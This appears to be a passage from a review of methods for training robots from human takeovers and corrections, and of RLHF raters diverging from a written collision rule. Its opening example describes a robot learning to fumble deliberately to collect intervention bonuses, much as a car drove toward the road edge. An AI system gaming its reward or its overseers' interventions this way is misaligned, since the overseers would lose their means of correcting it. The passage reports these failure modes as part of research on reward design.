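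Both estimates look ahead using *Q*(task), which keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 and a person takes over for 20 steps after the robot fumbles. With a single estimate, the fumble would be credited with nearly 0.5 in future bonuses, while success at the task earns 1. The robot could then learn to fumble, much as the car without a takeover penalty learned to drive towards the edge of the road.

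Q-OIL raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points over other methods, with about 30% less human effort. On a real two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of trials, while the best alternative never succeeded. Its advantage was largest when corrections were poor. Plain imitation was competitive when the simulated overseer was perfect.

Soft guidance suits an overseer who is trying to help with the task but often makes mistakes. However, the task reward from a violation can outweigh the correction, as it can with the learned gate in OHP-RL.

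### Which parts of a correction to trust

A correction can be reliable in one respect and careless in another. *BEE*, by Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), estimates this separately for each part of a robot's movement. A model learns to predict how a person would correct a proposed action and how much such corrections vary. The robot then seeks task reward while training holds down the average, over all parts of the action, of

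(policy's value − predicted correction)² / σ²,

where σ is the predicted spread of the corrections for that part. Across the seven joints of one arm, the actual spread differed about threefold. If the predictions match, the same departure from the correction costs about nine times as much on the steadiest joint as on the most variable one.

The table compares BEE with RLT, an earlier method that also trains on human corrections. Both had the same amount of robot data.

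| Task | Success, BEE | Success, RLT | Steps under human control, BEE | Steps under human control, RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 100% | 58.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 85% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 62.1% |
| Aligning a cloth | 90% | 73.3% | 65.3% | 85.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 90% | 76.7% | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average | 91.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 49.0% |

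A third method, which doesn't use takeovers, averaged 42.1%. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse, which is a concern for rare violations. BEE also measures whether corrections are consistent, not whether they are right, so if an operator always makes the same mistake, the spread is small and the method holds the robot closely to that mistake.

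The quality of corrections can also change during a single takeover. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that an operator controls through motion capture of their body and hands. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back in the first moments after taking over, while they adjust to the robot's posture. Training the robot simply to imitate the whole takeover made it perform worse than it had before any corrections.

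ROVE therefore separates this adjustment from the recovery that follows. It places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment, so the steps leading up to it get a low estimated value but the recovery doesn't. Training also gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected, so several clumsy recoveries don't cancel out a good one. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

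Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, reduced success at wiping from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials each, the difference is only three successes, but it fits the idea that the first moments of a takeover are poor examples.

### Two raters and 200 collisions

None of these methods can detect a judgment that is steady, prompt and different from the intended norm. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Ethical Decision Head*. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car can't avoid a collision and must keep going, swerve left or swerve right. A written rule selected the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. Two raters who had never studied ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes and chose the one they considered more ethical. A reward model trained on their choices supplied most of the agent's reward.

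The trained agent agreed with the written rule in 42.5% of test scenarios. Agreement peaked at 90.3% when training used a reward the team had designed instead of the human feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully.

The results may simply reflect a reward model that overfitted noise in the preferences, which is the explanation given in one of the paper's captions. The agent never swerved left, although the rule required it in half of the scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why it would swerve only right. The comparison is also between a final score, on 40 test scenarios, and a peak score.

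Two raters are enough to show that human feedback may accompany a large departure from a written rule, but Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two can't show what people in general prefer. If one person in three favoured self-sacrifice, two raters picked at random would both favour it one time in nine, and their agreement would look like a consensus. More raters would reduce that risk but wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to absorb such a bias, whereas neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random error.

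### Whether the divergence is an error

If the written rule is the standard, the raters' job was to apply it, and their preference for self-sacrifice is an error, however sincere. A written rule has advantages because people can debate it before anyone trains an agent on it, it applies equally to everyone, and engineers can use it to count false negatives. Mbrice and colleagues themselves question whether human feedback is the right tool for implementing a specific ethical theory.

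The opposing view is that a rule only summarises people's judgments, so if people consistently disagree with it, the rule is incomplete. The rule that let Pac-Man eat adjacent orange ghosts was incomplete in this way, since following it to the letter defeated its purpose. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a catastrophe is whatever the overseer finds unacceptable, so the overseer can make occasional mistakes but can't be consistently wrong. Mbrice and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that their agent learned ethics "as humans practice it". But two raters have no obvious authority to decide whom a car should hit.

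People's judgments also depend on what they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four codes covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. They asked some people whether an item broke the code and others only about the facts, such as whether a meal contained fried food, then worked out the violations from the factual answers. The two methods produced different labels. According to MIT's account of the study, models trained on the factual answers often judge more harshly than people would. People who have read a rule and mean to apply it may still excuse cases that its wording forbids, so taking the rule as the standard doesn't settle whose reading counts.

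Whether a behavior counts as an exploit depends on whether the standard is the written rule or the overseers' judgment. If overseers regularly excuse a delivery robot for cutting across a lawn when it is running late, the norm model will learn to permit this, and the robot will do it whenever it saves time. Under the written rule, the model is failing to detect a violation, but if the overseers' judgment is the standard, the robot has learned the norm correctly.

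Before refitting the model, engineers can show the overseer the recording, the label and the rule together. If the overseer changes the label, the original was probably a slip. If they stand by it, whoever is responsible for the norm has to decide whether to amend the rule or overrule the overseer. The label should stay out of the training pool until that decision is made.
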